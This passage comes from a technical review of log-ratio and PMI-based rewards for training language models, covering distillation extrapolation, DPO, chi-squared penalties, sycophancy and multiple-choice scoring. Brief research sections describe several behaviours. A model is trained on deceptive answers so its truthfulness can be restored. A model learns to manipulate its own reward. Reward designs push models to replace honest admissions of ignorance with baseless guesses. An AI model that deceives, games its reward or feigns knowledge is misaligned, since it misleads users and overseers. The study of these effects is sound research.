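Values of λ below 1 produced students between the original model and the teacher. At 1.25 the student outperformed its teacher, and at 1.5 training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Undertraining of the teacher doesn't seem to fully explain the student's lead, since another 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought the mathematics teacher to only 46.9%. With teachers trained for 1,200 steps, the advantage of λ = 1.25 over λ = 1 shrank from 1.5 points to 0.5 in mathematics and stayed about the same in programming, at 1.4.

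When the teacher is larger than the student and the reference is the student's own starting point, the log-ratio mixes what the teacher learned from reinforcement learning with every other difference between the two models. Using the teacher from before reinforcement learning as the reference removes those other differences. Yang and colleagues found that this produced better students in both subjects, but it requires access to the earlier version of the teacher and more computation.

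The cruder reference often works too. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, λ = 1.25 raised a 4-billion-parameter student's mathematics score from 42.6% to 45.3%. Fang, Zhong and colleagues found gains of 1.3 to 4.3 points in four pairings of Qwen3 models. In a fifth pairing, the teacher was MiMo, which is from a different model family, and extrapolation lowered the score from 50.7% to 44.4%. One pairing isn't enough to establish the cause, but a ratio between unrelated models contains the greatest number of irrelevant differences for extrapolation to amplify.

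### How little the small margins prove

*REOPD* tries to make extrapolation safer by giving each token its own λ:

λ_t = 1 + γ q_t, where q_t = exp(−d_t / 0.007) and d_t = π*/π − log(π*/π) − 1

The budget γ is the same for a whole batch of text and never exceeds 1. The weight q_t depends on how much the student's and teacher's probabilities for the token differ. It is 1 if they are equal, about one half if the teacher's probability is 10% higher than the student's, and practically zero if it is twice as high, in which case the token gets ordinary distillation without extrapolation.

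The experiments used the same student model as Yang and colleagues and the same tests:

| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 46.28 | 62.55 |
| λ = 1.25 | 47.47 | 61.72 |
| Best fixed λ | 47.47 (λ = 1.25) | 63.60 (λ = 1.5) |
| *REOPD* | 47.66 | 63.45 |

In mathematics, the new method's lead over λ = 1.25 comes from 7 of 3,840 answers. Random variation in the answers alone gives such a difference a standard error of up to 1.1 points, and variation between training runs would add to that. Even the 1.4-point lead over plain distillation could be due to chance. In programming, the new method trails the best fixed λ by about four answers in 2,868. Its advantage may be convenience, since it gets about the same result without a search for the best λ.

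Two other comparisons show how large the noise can be. Yang and colleagues found that λ = 1.25 improved programming by 1.3 points over λ = 1. In *REOPD*, the same change lowered the score by 0.5 points, averaged in the same way and with the same student model and number of steps. Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) ran extrapolation with λ = 1 in *D²-OPD*, which is mathematically the same as plain distillation. It scored 26.1%, while their plain distillation run scored 27.6%.

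Removing REOPD's token weights while keeping the shared budget, which can raise λ to 2 for every token, lowered accuracy in mathematics by 4.3 points. Fang, Wang and Pei got 32.1% with λ = 1.25 but 23.3% with λ = 2. Strong uniform extrapolation therefore seems to hurt, and weighting the tokens seems to prevent the damage. The average λ in REOPD's mathematics run reached 1.85 near the end without apparent harm.

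### Are the peaks rare tokens?

Yang and colleagues attribute the instability at λ = 1.5 to the student optimizing for peaks in the log-ratio, some of which are too high because of bias. *REOPD* adopts the same explanation. This seems like the same problem as the junk string, but neither paper measured how probable the tokens at the peaks were.

The success of token weights doesn't settle the matter, because REOPD's weights depend on disagreement, not rarity. While the student gives the junk string a probability of 10⁻¹² and the teacher gives it 10⁻⁹, the weight is zero. Once the student matches the teacher, the weight is 1, although the string is still extremely rare. The weight falls again as soon as the student overshoots. With the full budget of γ = 1, the formula balances when the student's probability is about 25% above the teacher's. A fixed λ of 2 would multiply the teacher's probability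 by 1,000, before rescaling. The weights therefore limit how far the student can overshoot on any token with a large log-ratio, common or rare.

The best measurement of where large log-ratios occur comes from Fang, Zhong and colleagues, who compared a teacher and a student on 11.3 million tokens of the student's mathematical writing. The average absolute value of the log-ratio was 1.23 for style and 0.35 for mathematical content. Style included formatting marks and words such as "let's", "next" and "finally". These are common in mathematical writing, so the largest average gaps weren't in obscure vocabulary. However, a common word can be very improbable at a particular position, and we can infer little about the extremes from an average. Many of the log-ratios must also be negative, because the average log-ratio of teacher to student can't be positive on text that the student samples.

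Fang, Wang and Pei deal with the tail most directly. To prevent the failure they had proved possible with a fixed λ, they set the direction of extrapolation separately from its distance. The direction combines two log-ratios, which compare the teacher with its own pretrained version and with the initial student. The distance is the KL divergence between the training target and the teacher at each position, and is capped at ε, usually 1.

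Their method trains the student at each position on the target probabilities of the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, including any the student would never have sampled. The student can therefore learn good tokens that on-policy rewards would miss, but sampling no longer filters out rare tokens. Excluding all but the teacher's top 16 does this instead, much like the plausibility constraint in contrastive decoding.

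The limit on distance is a weaker safeguard than it seems. They prove that if the teacher gives a group of tokens a total probability of ρ, the target can give the group at most

(ε + log 2) / log(1/ρ)

With ε = 1 and ρ = 10⁻⁹, this is 8%. The exact maximum is about 6%, which is still about 60 million times the teacher's figure.

Their experiments remove these safeguards one at a time. The table gives the student's average score, in percent, on three mathematics tests. The student has four billion parameters and the teacher has eight billion.

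| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 27.6 |
| Fixed λ = 1.25 | 32.1 |
| Full method | 47.2 |
| Without extrapolation | 34.2 |
| Without the limit ε | 43.3 |
| Without ε or the softer penalty | 42.7 |

Removing the limits did surprisingly little harm. With only the softer penalty left, extrapolation is as strong as with λ = 20. Without that penalty too, the target puts nearly all its probability on whichever of the 16 tokens has the highest combined log-ratio. In the invented example, λ = 5 was enough to fill the output with junk, but here the student lost about four points and still did far better than without extrapolation. Extreme ratios apparently do limited damage among tokens that the teacher ranks highly. This may depend on excluding all other tokens, but no experiment removed that restriction.

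With a larger teacher and student, loosening ε from 1 to 16 raised the score from 43.2% to 48.5%. If rare tokens were the main danger, one would expect the score to fall. However, each configuration was trained only once, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence.

Yang and colleagues also found that students trained with a higher λ write longer answers. Fang, Wang and Pei suggest that the ratio may overrate rare tokens that prolong or repeat the reasoning, but nobody has tested this. Yang and colleagues instead attribute the longer answers to a length bias in the implicit reward. Rare tokens could plausibly make extrapolation unstable, but so far the support for this claim comes from proofs about what can happen, and nobody has measured whether rare tokens caused the instability.

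### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

A log-ratio learned with DPO serves as an implicit reward, which has to generalise from the pairs in the dataset to new text. Razin and colleagues compared how well it and an explicit reward model generalise when both are trained on the same pairs, starting from the same language models. The explicit model calculates its reward from the list of numbers that the language model uses internally to represent the prompt and response.

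The experiments used six language models with one to eight billion parameters and three random seeds for each. After training on general conversation, the implicit models were usually less accurate at picking the better of two new responses, and also when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both kinds of model, the implicit models did as well or better, so their particular weakness was in handling changes of wording.

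The same weakness was more extreme in a simpler experiment. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

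Suppose a model answers in one word, choosing from "Yes", "No", "Sure" and "Nope", and the training data prefer "Yes" to "No". A language model gives each word a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between log π(Yes) and log π(No) equals the difference between their raw scores, so training raises the score of "Yes", lowers that of "No" and leaves the other two unchanged. The log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" therefore change by the same amount, and the implicit reward doesn't rank either above the other. Razin and colleagues prove that its accuracy on such unseen words stays at exactly 50%, provided training doesn't change the model's internal representations. An explicit reward model can do better because "Sure" and "Yes" have similar representations, so training it to reward "Yes" can also raise its reward for "Sure".

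In longer responses, the ranking can reverse. Making a word more probable at some position makes the alternatives less probable. A paraphrase of the preferred response consists largely of these alternatives, so its reward falls, while the reward of a paraphrased bad response rises.

This differs from a preference for rare outputs, because "Sure" scores no higher than "Nope" however common either word is. In longer responses, likely substitutes can lose more than unlikely ones, which might favor odd wording. Accuracy on paraphrases doesn't measure this effect. A test for rare-event bias would have to compare equally good responses that differ in reference probability.

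Low probabilities make a log-ratio vulnerable to error, but another of their experiments shows that the right training examples can make it accurate even for outputs that a model would almost never produce. They trained reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models chose the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, but couldn't generate a single valid route.

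### Responses missing from the preference data

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it puts no direct limit on responses outside the dataset. Suppose one pair of responses has a combined reference probability of 0.70, and all other responses share the remaining 0.30. Two trained models might look like this:

| Model | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses |
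|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| First trained model | 0.60 | 0.045 | 0.355 |
| Second trained model | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.785 |

In both trained models, the preferred response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected response's by log 10, or 2.30, so both models have the same DPO loss. But the second model has halved the probability of the preferred response and mostly produces text that nobody has judged.

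The KL penalty in DPO's derivation doesn't rule this out. The second model, like any other, is optimal for its own implicit reward. That reward is highest for the unjudged responses, and nothing in the dataset conflicts with this because the dataset doesn't include those responses.

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* reports that this happens in practice. It cites a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues in saying that DPO increasingly concentrates on unlearning rejected responses and so makes responses unlike the training data more likely. It attributes this partly to the slope of the loss, which is steeper for the rejected response's probability than for the preferred one's by a factor of π(preferred)/π(rejected), or 13 in the second model. But that factor depends on the choice of units, since the two slopes are always equal in size when measured in log-probabilities. The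 paper's stronger point is that the two responses usually share many tokens, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other, which matters for refusals too.

Text missing from the data isn't necessarily rare. If training only lowers the raw score of a rejected response, the probability it loses goes to the other responses in proportion to their existing probabilities, so common responses gain the most. Real models share parameters among responses, so a response can gain more or less than its proportional share. Evidence that DPO produces unfamiliar responses therefore does not yet show rare-event bias.

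The anonymous paper proposes a loss that depends on each log-ratio separately instead of only on their difference. In its basic form, the loss raises the probability of a preferred response until it is twice the reference probability, and lowers it if it goes above that. This removes the reward for extreme ratios, but a good response with a reference probability of one in a million has a target of only two in a million.

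### A penalty stronger than KL

A KL penalty restrains rare outputs only weakly because its cost grows with the logarithm of the ratio. A chi-squared penalty grows much faster. Writing z for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), it can be defined as

½ Σ_y π_ref(y|x) (z − 1)²

Under a KL limit of 1, the probability of a group of tokens could rise from 10⁻⁹ to about 6%, while a chi-squared limit of 1 would cap it at 0.0045%.

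In 2024, Audrey Huang and colleagues combined the two penalties in a method called chi-squared preference optimization. When both penalties have weight β, the reward that makes a model optimal changes from β log z to β (z + log z), plus a constant for each prompt. The method replaces the log-ratio in DPO's loss with this expression. With β = 1, the preferred response's lead becomes 3.65 for the first trained model in the last table and 2.75 for the second. The loss is now lower for the model that kept the preferred response probable.

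The same change tames extrapolation in the invented example. With λ = 4, the optimum under each penalty is:

| Penalty | A: correct answer | B: "I don't know" | C: rare claim | D: junk string | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 41.6% | 16.4% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| KL and chi-squared | 76.3% | 13.5% | 0.08% | under 0.00000001% | 10.1% |

The stronger penalty suppresses rare behaviours that should become common, as well as junk strings. Suppose a teacher has rightly learned to give a certain response 90% of the time, while the reference model gives it 0.1% of the time. With λ = 1, a KL penalty lets the student reach 90%, but the combined penalty holds it to about 0.8%. Giving the reward more weight would help, but it would also make other rare outputs more common.

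The new expression, z + log z, ranks responses to a prompt in the same order as log z, because both increase with z. A program that picks the best of 100 answers would make the same choices with either, so the new expression does not fix the log-ratio's flaws as a score.

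## Honesty: admissions of ignorance and answers that fit many prompts

A reward that divides a reply's probability by its probability under other prompts can, depending on the denominator, give low scores to replies that fit many prompts, such as "I don't know." Even when it does, it is too strong to conclude that training will replace admissions of ignorance with specific claims, true or not.

### Removing "I don't know" from dialogue

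The earliest reward of this kind was built to stop models from answering "I don't know". In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained neural networks on film subtitles and Twitter conversations. When the input was "How old are you?", the subtitle model ranked "I don't know" first and "Twenty-five" far below it. Four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of that model's output.

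Li and colleagues instead chose the reply T to a message S with the highest value of

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

When λ = 1, the formula gives the PMI between message and reply. A smaller λ keeps part of the base rate, as the smoothing power of 0.75 does for word pairs. The formula was used only to choose replies, not to train the model.

Subtracting log p(T) produced ungrammatical sentences because it penalises fluent text along with stock phrases. In theory, a weight λ below 1 prevents this, since a garbled sentence should lose more from log p(T|S) than it gains from −λ log p(T). In practice, the same tail error gave some garbled sentences too high a value of p(T|S), so they were selected.

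Li and colleagues found two ways around the problem. The first subtracts the log-probabilities of only the first few words, because those words largely determine the rest of the sentence and the ungrammatical parts tended to come late. The second uses the ordinary model to generate a long list of candidates, then reranks them, giving weight to p(S|T), the probability of the message given the reply. The candidates were mostly grammatical already, so the list worked much like a plausibility constraint. The table shows overlap with human replies (BLEU, out of 100) and the number of different word pairs as a percentage of all words generated.

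| Method | Twitter: BLEU | Twitter: variety | Subtitles: BLEU | Subtitles: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable reply | 4.31 | 10.7 | 1.28 | 1.4 |
| Penalty on first words | 4.86 | 17.5 | 1.74 | 6.6 |
| Reranked list | 5.22 | 27.0 | 1.44 | 3.0 |

Human judges also preferred the reranked Twitter replies by a modest margin, but they were instructed to favour specific replies over generic ones. Nobody checked whether the replies were true, a question that makes little sense for many of them. After the change, the reply to "How much time do you have here?" went from "I don't know" to "Not long enough. Sorry, sir.", and the candidates for "How old are you?" included "Twenty-eight", "Five" and "Long". A program has no age, so "I don't know" was hardly an honest admission, but "Twenty-eight" is a specific claim with no basis.

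### Why even a selective admission scores low

One might expect the penalty to spare a model that admits ignorance only when it should. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" 80% of the time on the tenth of questions that it can't answer, and never on the rest. Averaged over all questions, the reply has a probability of 8%. One of the hard questions asks when a little-known bridge opened, and the model divides the remaining 20% equally among ten different years. Each year has a probability of 2% here and, say, 0.001% averaged over all questions. The PMI between question and reply is then:

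- "I don't know": log (0.80/0.08) = 2.30
- "1847": log (0.02/0.00001) = 7.60

The guess scores much higher than the admission, although the model gives it one-fortieth of the probability. The reason is the ceiling on scores, which is 2.53 for a reply with an average probability of 8%, however well it fits the prompt.

The penalty applies to the wording, though, not to ignorance itself. "I don't know when the bridge at Harwick opened" fits only one question. If the model gave that sentence a probability of 80% for that question and 0.001% on average, it would score 11.3, higher than every guess. So the first premise holds for the bare phrase but not for every admission of ignorance.

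### Preference pairs from unrelated prompts

Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, train on a reward of this kind with a method called MIPO, which needs no human labels. The model's answer to a prompt is the preferred response, and its answer to a random other prompt is the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs. In a version for personalization, the model generates the rejected response from the same prompt, with the user's description of themselves removed or replaced by another user's.

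The best way to tell the two kinds of response apart is to compare how probable each is given the prompt with how probable it is overall. The reward that DPO learns from enough such pairs is therefore the PMI under the original model, plus a constant for each prompt. With a penalty weight of β, the optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y)]^(1/β)

where π_ref(y) is the response's average probability over prompts. The KL penalty doesn't cancel the denominator here, because the penalty compares the new model with π_ref(y|x) and the reward divides by π_ref(y).

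With β = 1, the bare "I don't know" in the bridge example falls from 80% to 2%, and the ten guesses together rise from 20% to 98%. If the longer admission replaced the bare one, the guesses would instead fall to 0.6%. A smaller β makes both shifts more extreme. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but the reward still shifts the probabilities in these directions.

The reward can still favor true answers over false ones, because it ranks answers that are equally rare overall by how likely the model thinks they are. If the model gives the right year a probability of 60% and an equally rare wrong year 30%, the right year is twice as likely before training and four times as likely at the optimum with β = 1. The reward therefore helps on questions where the model's best guess is usually right, but does harm where the model should have declined to guess.

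The published results are consistent with the predicted benefit. Nam and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice science questions. Average accuracy rose for all five, from 37.7% to 45.3% for the smallest Llama model but only from 91.7% to 92.2% for the largest Qwen model. These figures use the best of several ways of choosing rejected responses, so they somewhat overstate the typical gain. Using random letters and digits as rejected responses gave smaller gains, so the method did more than teach the models to avoid nonsense.

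In the personalization tests, language models judged the responses against ones that people had preferred or GPT-4o had written. MIPO raised the average win rate by about 2 to 13 percentage points for four of the models and by about 24 for the fifth, compared with just including the user's description in the prompt. Rewarding the PMI computed with the model's current version, rather than its original version, did worse in most cases. This lowered one small Qwen model's win rate on one dataset from 63.5% to 39.7%, while MIPO raised it to 78.8%. Nam and colleagues suspect that the model learned to manipulate its own probabilities. The Qwen model described earlier, whose answers shrank to a few tokens, could also raise its reward in this way.

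None of these tests gives credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that replaced every "I don't know" with a guess could raise its scores on the accuracy tests but not lower them.

### A bonus for being unlikely elsewhere

Shen and colleagues use a much weaker dose. Their method, CREDIT, starts from the self-distillation reward and subtracts λ times the log-probability that the scoring copy, which sees the feedback, gives the token when an unrelated prompt x′ replaces the real one. Summed over a response, the reward contains the term

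−λ log π(y|x′)

averaged over unrelated prompts. Shen and colleagues call it an "anti-genericity bonus". Subtracting the entire self-distillation reward under the other prompt would leave no such term, but they subtract only the half that includes the feedback, which saves computation.

With λ set to 0.1, making a one-token answer a million times rarer under other prompts multiplies the probability that training aims for by about 4. In MIPO with β = 1, the factor would be a million. The feedback also offers protection, because a copy of the model that is shown the right answer gives a wrong guess little probability before any such multiplication.

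A large λ could undo that protection. CREDIT keeps the feedback in place when it changes the prompt, so a right answer that appears in the feedback may be likely under any prompt and get almost no bonus. Suppose the scoring copy assigns the right answer a probability of 95% under every prompt, and a wrong answer 1% under the real prompt and 0.01% under others. At λ = 0.1 the right answer is still about 38 times as likely as the wrong one, but at λ = 0.5 the two are about equally likely. Shen and colleagues found that programming results declined as λ rose above 0.1. They attribute the decline to a weaker training signal, and nobody has tested whether the smaller bonus for right answers also contributes.

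With the correction at λ = 0.1, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 67.0% on four science subjects and a test of tool use, compared with 66.0% for self-distillation without the correction. A seven-billion-parameter OLMo model averaged 68.2% with the correction and 63.8% without it. More than half of OLMo's gain came from biology, where its score rose from 42.0% to 54.1%, but each of those two figures has a margin of error of more than 11 points. On programming problems, Qwen's score rose from 48.1% to 49.8%. All these tasks have correct answers, and the tests do not reward a model for recognising that it cannot answer correctly.

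### When PMI sets only the strength of training

PMI can also enter training without favouring specific claims. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, start from ordinary preference pairs, so the labels determine which response the model should favour. PMI only determines how far ahead the preferred response has to be. The required lead is

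γ = 0.3 + 1.3 exp(−max(0, ΔPMI))

where ΔPMI is the preferred response's PMI with the prompt minus the rejected response's. The larger γ is, the harder the pair pulls on the model.

Suppose a labeller preferred "I don't know" to a confident falsehood. The admission has the lower PMI, so γ takes its maximum of 1.6. If the labeller had preferred the specific claim, γ would be close to 0.3. When the two responses start with equal scores, preferring the admission produces a training update about 45% larger than preferring the claim. A generic reply's low PMI therefore strengthens the update in its favour whenever people prefer it.

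With the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, the method slightly outperformed its best competitor on an instruction-following test, by 49.1% to 48.5%. Liao and colleagues also tested it on human preferences for helpful and harmless responses, where it averaged 64.8% compared with 61.8% for DPO. They included mathematics and difficult science questions, but no test of abstention.

The loss of honest admissions of ignorance is a prediction from the formulas, and none of the three methods comes with a measurement that tests it. A simple test would be to count how often a model admits ignorance before and after training, separately for questions it can answer and questions it can't.

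### The same reply under other denominators

The prediction applies only to rewards that compare a prompt with other prompts. In the bridge example, suppose that the model is a tuned one, and that its pretrained version seldom admitted ignorance. The pretrained version gave "I don't know" a probability of 1% and each of the ten years 5%. Suppose also that a copy of the tuned model that can see the correct year, which isn't 1847, gives both "I don't know" and "1847" a probability of 0.1%. The three comparisons then give:

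| Comparison | "I don't know" | "1847" |
|---|---|---|
| Own prompt and other prompts | 2.30 | 7.60 |
| Tuned and pretrained model | 4.38 | −0.92 |
| With and without the correct answer in view | −6.68 | −3.00 |

With the pretrained model as the baseline, the admission scores higher because tuning made it much more common, regardless of how many other questions it fits. Liao and colleagues make a similar point in general terms. By Bayes' rule, the log-ratio of two models contains the difference between their overall log-probabilities for the response. If tuning hardly changed how common a stock phrase is, this difference is close to zero, so the phrase's popularity barely affects its score.

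This denominator can also cause the opposite kind of dishonesty, where a model claims not to know things it knows. In the earlier example with four answers, the tuned model usually gave the correct answer, but choosing the best of 100 samples by this log-ratio nearly always returned "I don't know".

When the scoring copy of the model is given the correct answer, an admission of ignorance scores lowest of all. This is because a copy that has the answer is unlikely to admit ignorance, not because the admission is generic. Training then pushes the other copy to imitate the scoring copy without having seen the answer. A similar mismatch can affect words of doubt in a model's reasoning.

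### The Bayesian truth serum

Economists have used a log-ratio for the opposite purpose, to make honest answers pay. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the score for answer k as

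log (x_k / y_k) + α Σ_j x_j log (p_j / x_j)

Here x_k is the share of respondents who gave answer k, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and p_j is this respondent's own prediction for answer j. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part penalises bad predictions and is zero only for a perfect one.

Suppose 100 people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (It isn't; Harrisburg is.) Sixty-five answer yes and predict that 90% will agree with them. The 35 who answer no know that it's a common mistake, and predict that 70% will say yes. With α = 1, the scores are:

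| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score for answer | Score for prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 82.4% | −0.24 | −0.23 | −0.46 |
| No | 35% | 14.7% | 0.87 | −0.01 | 0.86 |

The minority earns more because its answer is surprisingly common. Honesty is rewarded because respondents should expect the group to underestimate how common their true opinion is. Their own opinion gives them extra evidence that others share it, so they expect it to be more common than others do. Those who answer no predict that 30% will say no, while those who answer yes predict only 10%.

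The denominator here is a prediction about the same question, so a reply isn't penalized for fitting other questions. If 20% of respondents answered "I don't know" and the group had predicted 10%, that answer would score log 2, or 0.69.

Prelec proved that, under certain assumptions, honesty is each respondent's best strategy when everyone else is honest. Respondents must share the same prior beliefs about how common each answer is and update them by Bayes' rule. Their opinions must be independent draws from the same population, and respondents with different opinions must expect different shares for the answers. Each respondent must try to maximise their own score, and the group must be large enough that one person's answer hardly changes the shares.

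The last assumption guards against the small-count problem that affects word pairs. In a group of eight, an answer that only one respondent gives has a share of 12.5%. If the group predicted 1%, that answer scores 2.53, even if the respondent gave it by mistake.

The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, uses the same two kinds of report to choose an answer for the whole group. As *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) states it, the rule selects the answer whose actual count exceeds its expected count by the most. In the Philadelphia example, it would choose "no". The rule uses a difference rather than a ratio, which matters when there are more than two answers. An answer with an actual share of 1% and a predicted share of 0.01% has a ratio of 100, far above the 2.4 for "no", but the difference between its shares is less than one percentage point. Using the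 difference therefore avoids most of the bias towards rare answers, much as MWLR does.

### Peer prediction with language models

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's opinions. The model received true-or-false questions together with the user's view. Its own samples served as the respondents, each giving an answer and a prediction of how many samples would answer "true". With training, the share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The reward never used the correct answers, but it worked about as well as training on them.

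Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the extra reward for rarer answers causes the effect. The effect also occurred with a related scoring rule that gives this extra reward but needs no predictions, and it disappeared with two rules that don't give it. They call this explanation a conjecture because they compared only four rules on one dataset.

However, removing the score for predictions while keeping the log-ratio eliminated the benefit, so the log-ratio seems to reward honest answers only when the predictions are honest too. One likely reason is that a sample's own prediction is part of the denominator. Without a penalty for bad predictions, a sample can raise its score by predicting that nobody will give its answer.

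Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, avoid that weakness by having a separate model compute the probabilities. This scoring model estimates how likely participant t's answer is, with and without having read participant s's answer to the same question. Participant s then earns

log Pr(A_t|A_s) − log Pr(A_t)

This is a PMI, but the denominator belongs to the other participant's answer, so an answer can't gain simply by being rare.

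Suppose the scoring model gives a participant a 50% chance of answering "Harrisburg". Reading another participant's "Harrisburg" raises this to 80%, reading "Philadelphia" lowers it to 20%, and reading "I don't know" leaves it unchanged. If the participant answers "Harrisburg", the three replies receive rewards of 0.47, −0.92 and 0. An uninformative admission of ignorance ranks below a correct answer but above a misleading one, as it should.

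In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then restored most of the lost accuracy by using DPO on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, with a scoring model of only 135 million parameters. Asking the scoring model directly which answers were good worked less well, as did asking a seven-billion-parameter judge. This is evidence that a reward in the form of PMI can favour true answers. But the improvement was in a model that had been deliberately trained to deceive, and the same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. Qiu and colleagues also measured only accuracy, not whether the model admitted ignorance when it should.

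Language models satisfy some of Prelec's assumptions better than people do, and others much worse. Samples from one model on one prompt are independent draws from the same distribution, and they automatically share the same prior beliefs. But those beliefs may be false. Human surveys can benefit from an informed minority that knows what everyone else gets wrong, whereas samples from a single model differ only in the random choices made during sampling. The method also works only if the model predicts its own answers imperfectly. If every sample predicted the group's answers exactly, actual and predicted shares would be equal and no answer would earn any reward.

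The assumption of self-interest is doubtful too, because training changes all the samples together. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a group that adopts the same answering rule in advance can't score higher on the log-ratio than it would by being honest. Qiu and colleagues give guarantees for a participant that deceives alone and name collusion as an open problem. In their training experiment, only one of the four participants had instructions to deceive.

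Using models from different companies might provide more independent opinions, but the panel is usually small. In *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), three models from different providers marked student work. The usual comparison of votes with predictions assumes a large panel, so the researchers instead averaged the models' predicted marks and chose the most likely one, a method that does not measure surprise. They also leave open whether such models are independent.

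If models share a misconception, their agreement looks like evidence that it is true. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Denisov-Blanch and others, who found that polling models does not consistently improve accuracy and can amplify shared errors. They also cite a 2023 result by Naman Goel that surprisingly likely responses are more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The common answer to such questions is often false, so correcting for how common an answer is can favor the true one.

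## Calibration: base rates and expressions of doubt

An answer can have a high log-ratio and still probably be wrong, because the log-ratio leaves out the base rate. You therefore can't infer from a log-ratio alone how often such answers are right, as you can from a calibrated model's confidence. When a calibrated model gives its answers 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right.

Suppose a piece of evidence is 50 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. If one in 1,000 such claims is true, the odds before the evidence are 1 to 999. The evidence raises them to 50 to 999, which is a probability of 50/1,049, or about 4.8%. The table shows the probability after the same evidence at other base rates.

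| Base rate | Probability after the evidence | PMI of claim and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 84.7% | 2.14 |
| 1% | 33.6% | 3.51 |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 3.86 |

The evidence is equally strong in every row, but PMI is highest where the claim is least likely to be true. The 50 is a likelihood ratio, meaning that the evidence is 50 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. PMI is the log of a different ratio, the claim's probability after the evidence over its probability before, so a PMI of log 50 would raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to exactly 5.0%. The two ratios are nearly equal for rare claims and differ widely for common ones.

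One can convert log-ratios into confidence by checking how often answers with each score are right, but only if the answers have similar base rates. A PMI of 2.14 means a probability of 84.7% for a claim with a base rate of 10%, but only 8.5% for one with a base rate of 1%.

### Multiple-choice tests

Dividing by the base rate helps when the base rate measures something irrelevant to the question, such as how often people use a certain phrase. One way to give a language model a multiple-choice test is to compute each option's probability as a continuation of the question and pick the most probable option. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that this penalises correct answers with unusual wording. In one example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but the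 model gives most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list.

Their remedy divides each option's probability by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Option | After the question | After the neutral prompt | Ratio | Ratio as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 100 | 94% |
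| Puddle | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 3 | 3% |
| Cup | 0.0006 | 0.0003 | 2 | 2% |
| Coffee cup | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 1 | 1% |

"Cup" has the highest probability after the question, and "Whirlpool bath" has the highest ratio. The last column can serve as a measure of confidence because the test supplies the missing base rates. If the four options are equally likely to be correct beforehand, and one joint distribution underlies both sets of predictions, then by Bayes' rule each option's probability of being correct is proportional to its ratio.

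Holtzman and colleagues tested the method on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. For the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, accuracy in percent on five of the tests was:

| Test | Plain probability | Average log-probability per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
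| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The base rate carries useful information in the last two tests. Many correct answers in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, are stock phrases, so they have high base rates. In HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, many wrong options are oddly worded text from GPT-2, and dividing by the base rate removes a clue that they are odd.

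To check their explanation, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a test about causes and effects. They put the options first and had the model score the same sentence after each one, so wording couldn't favour any option. If wording had been the main problem, plain probability should have done better on the reversed test. It did better for four of eight models, the same for one, and worse for three, including the two largest. PMI clearly helps on some tests, but these results are weak evidence for their explanation of why.

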